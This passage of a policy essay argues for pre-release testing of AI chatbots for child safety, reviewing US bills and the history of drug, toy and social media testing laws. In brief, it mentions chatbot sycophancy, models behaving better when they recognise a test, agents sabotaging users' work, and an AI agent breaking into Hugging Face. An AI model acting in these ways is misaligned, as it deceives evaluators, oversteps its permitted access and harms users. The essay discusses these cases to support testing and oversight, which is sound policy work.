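Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a stronger requirement in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced on 29 September 2025, 13 days after parents testified to Hawley's subcommittee. It would make frontier developers take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could still release a model with bad results. It doesn't appear to have become law. The same senators' GUARD Act doesn't require testing.

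Three newer proposals would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a release, with independent organisations doing the testing.
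- Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies may be treating the government's opinion as a condition of release, although the executive order gives the government no legal power to require this. Whether any of these bills would help a suicidal user depends on the standards that regulators write. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and a company could release several new chatbots in that time.

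### What the two kinds of test could share

A child-safety test and a frontier test would have much the same requirements. Testers need access to an unreleased model, including a version without filters, and enough time to use it. They also need protection for trade secrets and independence from the developer. Someone must be able to delay the release if the results are bad. Once a government has set this up to test for hacking, adding conversations with simulated teenagers would take fairly little extra work. An agency that started with child-safety tests could also add frontier tests fairly easily, but it would need a secure way to handle information about weapons.

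The tests themselves are less alike. When testers look for a dangerous capability, they push the model as hard as they can, because one success may show that it could help someone build a weapon. In a child-safety test, they need to know how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A model that writes a harmful reply unprompted in one conversation out of 100 is probably unsafe for a teenager, while one that is merely able to write such a reply may not be.

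Tests for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer didn't intend, are a closer match. A sycophantic chatbot has learned to win approval instead of helping the user, which is a mild form of the same problem. In both cases testers are looking for a tendency, the model may behave better if it recognises the test, and the cause may lie in what the developer rewarded. A regulator who learned to investigate how training produces sycophancy could use the same skills to investigate more dangerous kinds of misalignment.

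Even a very good child-safety test wouldn't reveal whether a model can find software flaws or whether an agent will sabotage its user's work. It would also come too late to prevent some harms if it were required only before release. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released one of the models involved. The SAFE AI Act's rule on internal use would address that gap.

Frontier tests miss just as much about harm to children. A tester checking whether a model can help with hacking won't open a teen account, leave the memory on for a month and see whether the chatbot discourages the user from seeing friends. Frontier laws also don't cover many smaller companies. A child-safety requirement would have to depend on the product and who uses it, even if the model took little computation to train.

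### Objections to a requirement

Having clinicians review a conversation costs much more than simulating one. As a made-up example, suppose that each long conversation costs $10 to generate and grade, and that three clinicians each spend half an hour, at $150 an hour, on each of the 500 conversations that the AI grader flags. A test of 10,000 conversations would then cost $100,000 for computing and $112,500 for clinicians. OpenAI could easily afford that every month. A delayed launch would probably bother it more, especially if a competitor was about to release a model.

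**Small firms.** The same $212,500 could put a company with five employees out of business. Legislators could base the duty on the number of users and let small companies run a free test such as VERA-MH. A company that builds on someone else's model could also rely on the developer's results and test only what it has changed. Revenue is a poor basis for an exemption, since Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users by 2024 and was still losing money two years later.

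Small firms would also suffer most if every state required a different test. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork of rules, and recommends industry best practices instead. A patchwork would be a real burden, but states could avoid much of it by accepting one another's test results. Voluntary standards are a less convincing answer because OpenAI has released models after its own tests showed they had got worse.

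A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and anyone can then train the safeguards away. A requirement to retest after every change therefore makes little sense for the original developer. It makes more sense for the company that offers a chatbot to the public, as Character.AI did with open-weight models. The developer could still test the model once before publishing it. Neither requirement would cover someone who runs a modified model at home, but age checks and parental controls wouldn't either.

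A company could argue that a pass mark violates its free speech rights by letting the government decide what a chatbot may say. It could also object on free speech grounds to having to publish its results. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept California from enforcing a rule that made online companies assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material, because the rule probably violated the First Amendment. The court objected largely to making companies give opinions about harmful content and plan how to reduce children's exposure to it.

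Reporting the number of failures on a fixed test would avoid much of that, since the number is a fact about a product. But someone has to decide which replies count as failures, and one trained clinician sometimes gives a conversation the best grade while another gives it the worst. Legislators could reduce the risk by limiting the test to replies that almost every clinician would reject, such as encouraging a suicidal user to act on a plan. Such a test would leave out much of the sycophancy the families complain about.

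## Earlier harms to children and the testing laws that followed

Congress has required companies to test products before selling them, often after children were hurt. Its 1938 and 1962 laws cover every new drug. A 2008 law requires independent testing, but only of children's products. Social media companies have faced years of hearings and lawsuits over harm to teenagers, but federal law still doesn't require them to test anything before release.

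Scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow tragedies, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). In that account, a disaster angers the public and politicians respond with rules. This fits the drug laws reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why one law covers everyone and another only children.

### The 1937 elixir deaths

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that people had used safely as a tablet or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and no law required it to test for toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's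 *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for recovering it.

Congress had been considering a new drug law since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill, says the drafters kept the FDA as a police force that acted after a company broke the law (Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*). A licensing system would have protected people better, but he thought it was politically impossible and doubted the science was ready. He also thought the deaths could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills.

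After the deaths, Congress added a section on new drugs. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths and five years after the first bill. A company had to send the government its safety studies, a list of the drug's ingredients, and a description of the methods and controls it used to make the drug. If the government didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a file with the test results and an account of how the developer trained the model.

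The FDA says in its official history that public outcry over the deaths pushed the whole bill through Congress. But Cavers, writing five months after it passed, says that most newspapers ignored the bill, apparently because they feared losing advertising, and that the public knew almost nothing about it. He also says there was seldom much doubt that some law would pass. If he is right, the deaths explain the testing requirement better than they explain the law as a whole.

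Earlier deaths had not led Congress to require safety testing of new drugs. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it without better safety data. The 1938 law had largely worked, but the company seeking approval had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. Doctors linked 17 US births with defects to the drug.

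Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. He was mainly interested in high prices and misleading advertising, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. When thalidomide became major news in 1962, he reintroduced his bill with clauses the FDA had written to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

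The amendments required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. Previously, they could sell it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Companies also had to prove that the drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The FDA could set manufacturing standards and had to inspect factories regularly. These changes applied to drugs for adults as well as children.

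The law also required patients in trials to give informed consent. Under a similar rule for chatbots, OpenAI would probably have needed consent from the users it tested its April 2025 update on.

### Lead in toys

The toy law followed a year of recalls, without a comparable death toll. The child-safety group Kids In Danger counted 231 US recalls of children's products in 2007. More than 100 recalls that year involved lead, which can damage children's brains. On 14 August, Mattel recalled about 9 million toys, including 253,000 toy cars with lead paint and millions of play sets with magnets that children could swallow. The government had no reports of injuries from those toys, according to The Washington Times (2007), though magnets in other toys had killed at least one child.

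Exactly a year later, President George W. Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The House had passed it by 424 to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. The law set strict lead limits and made a voluntary toy safety standard compulsory. Manufacturers must also use an accredited laboratory to test any product designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. Some other provisions, such as stronger recall powers for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), cover products for all ages.

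Because of the word "mainly," the testing rule doesn't cover many things that children use. CPSC's *Children's Products* explains that an ordinary pen is a "general use" product even if children write with it, but that childish decorations might make it a children's product. A television is a general use product no matter how much children watch it. A company can't avoid the rule just by labeling a toy for adults, because the CPSC also considers how the company markets the toy and who is likely to use it.

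By this standard, ChatGPT would almost certainly be a general use product. ChatGPT for Teens would probably fall outside the rule too, because its users are 13 to 17. A talking teddy bear running on the same model would count as a children's product, but the existing tests would cover hazards such as lead and small parts, not what the bear said.

Toy recalls fell from 107 in 2007 to 15 in 2017, and the Consumer Federation of America (2018) attributes the drop largely to the testing requirement. Recalls would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because 2007 was an exceptional year in which regulators and journalists were looking hard for lead.

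### Social media

Congress has been hearing about social media and teenagers since at least 2021, when former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified about the company's internal research. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the next year. That bill and an update to the children's privacy law have passed the Senate before, but neither has reached the president, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. The House took more than four years to pass its own version of the safety act.

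Lawsuits produced results sooner. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The states that sued Meta in 2023 settled in August 2026, but the terms that the California Attorney General announced don't include testing new features before release. An auditor and the states will check whether the changes work as intended, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026), but teenagers will already be using the changed apps by then.

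### What might explain the difference

The table compares the four cases with chatbots on five conditions that may have helped produce a testing law or determined whom it covered.

| Condition | 1938 drug law | 1962 amendments | 2008 toy law | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill already drafted | Yes, without the new-drug section | Yes, mainly on prices and marketing | No, but a voluntary toy standard existed | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, several |
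| An existing agency | FDA | FDA | CPSC | FTC, which doesn't approve products | FTC, which doesn't approve products |
| A measurable hazard | Yes | Yes, once doctors knew what to look for | Yes | Disputed | Partly |
| A clear cause of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, though few reported injuries | Disputed | Disputed |
| Separate products for children | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Most of the difference in scope probably comes from whether children's products were separate from adults'. Two-thirds of the people who died from the elixir were adults, and the same bottle could go to a parent or a child. Thalidomide harmed babies whose mothers had taken it, so a safer children's version would not have helped. But a toy company can use lead-free paint on toys without changing anything it sells to adults, so Congress could protect children from lead without making makers of pens and televisions pay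 for laboratory tests.

OpenAI can give teenagers their own accounts, filters and system prompt, but the model underneath is largely the one adults use. A law might treat that model the way the toy rules treat components. A paper clip is normally a general use product, but the CPSC says it has to meet children's standards if a company puts it in a children's magnet kit. If legislators treated the model as a component of a teen chatbot, the developer would have to test the model itself, and adults would benefit from any retraining that followed. Adults would gain little from a law that required tests only of the teen version's filters and settings.

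The cause of death was unusually clear in 1937. The victims, who had drunk less than six gallons of the elixir in total, had the same symptoms of kidney failure, and a laboratory found the poison in the bottle. Suicide usually has several causes, so OpenAI can dispute that ChatGPT caused a death, as it does in the Raines' case. The toy law suggests that a testing law can pass without a death toll, but scientists already agreed that lead was dangerous, and they don't agree about the effects of sycophancy.

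Measurement is less of an obstacle to requiring chatbot tests than it looks. A laboratory can report lead in parts per million, whereas clinicians sometimes disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was good or harmful. But in the 1962 amendments, Congress required companies to show through controlled studies that their drugs worked, even though a drug may help one patient and do nothing for another. Chatbot tests would produce the same general type of statistical evidence.

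The toy law could also draw on an existing safety standard. Tests such as VERA-MH could serve the same purpose for chatbots, although clinicians have had much less time to try them than toy companies had to try their standard.

The lack of a suitable agency may matter more than the lack of a perfect test. The FTC can investigate chatbot companies and sue them, but it doesn't approve products. The law the CPSC enforces covers any "article" sold to consumers, which doesn't obviously include an app. The FDA has the most relevant experience. It had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI. But the FDA's authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for. Cavers noted that under the 1938 law even soap could become a drug if its maker claimed it treated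 a disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could similarly fall under the FDA's authority, but OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant.

Having a bill already drafted helps because legislators can amend it quickly after a disaster, though the example of social media shows that a draft isn't enough. The amendments may go well beyond the original bill. The 1933 drug bill had no approval system for new drugs, and Kefauver's hearings began with drug prices. Similarly, the GUARD Act had no testing requirement in 2026, but Congress could add one if it took up the bill again after another widely reported death.

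Free speech protections also separate chatbots and social media from drugs and toys. The First Amendment doesn't protect a company's use of lead paint on a toy car. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics of Meta's settlement think its terms would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. This may be one reason social media companies have agreed to changes that Congress hasn't required.

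Companies can also influence how far a law goes. Cavers thought the drug, food and cosmetics industries did not try to defeat the 1930s bill outright because they feared losing customers' goodwill. Instead, they tried to keep the law narrow while persuading the public that it was adequate. Technology groups' preference for California's SB 243 over the broader AB 1064 looks similar, though they also had reasonable objections to AB 1064's wording. An age-check law could likewise reduce pressure for testing by making the problem look solved.

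### How much four cases can prove

We can learn little from these four cases about which conditions lead to major laws. The cases are well known partly because three of them ended in such laws, so they exclude most of the harms that Congress ignored. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Social media also differs from the toy case in several ways, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered. And it is easy to pick conditions that fit when we already know how each case ended.

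In 1901 contaminated medicines killed children in St. Louis and Camden, New Jersey. Congress responded with the Biologics Act of 1902, the earliest law in *History of Federal Regulation*'s list of major drug legislation. It required licences for makers of vaccines and similar medicines, for children and adults alike. This supports the idea that harm to children can lead to broad rules when children and adults use the same kind of product. But dinitrophenol had killed people for years without prompting a testing law, so even deaths with a fairly clear cause may not be enough to bring one about.

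Testing can also become mandatory without a disaster. When some aviation certification became compulsory in 1926, industry leaders supported it because they thought aircraft wouldn't reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Congress tightened the standards after later crashes, including one over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Chatbot companies could support testing for a similar reason if schools or insurers refused to deal with those whose models hadn't passed an independent test.
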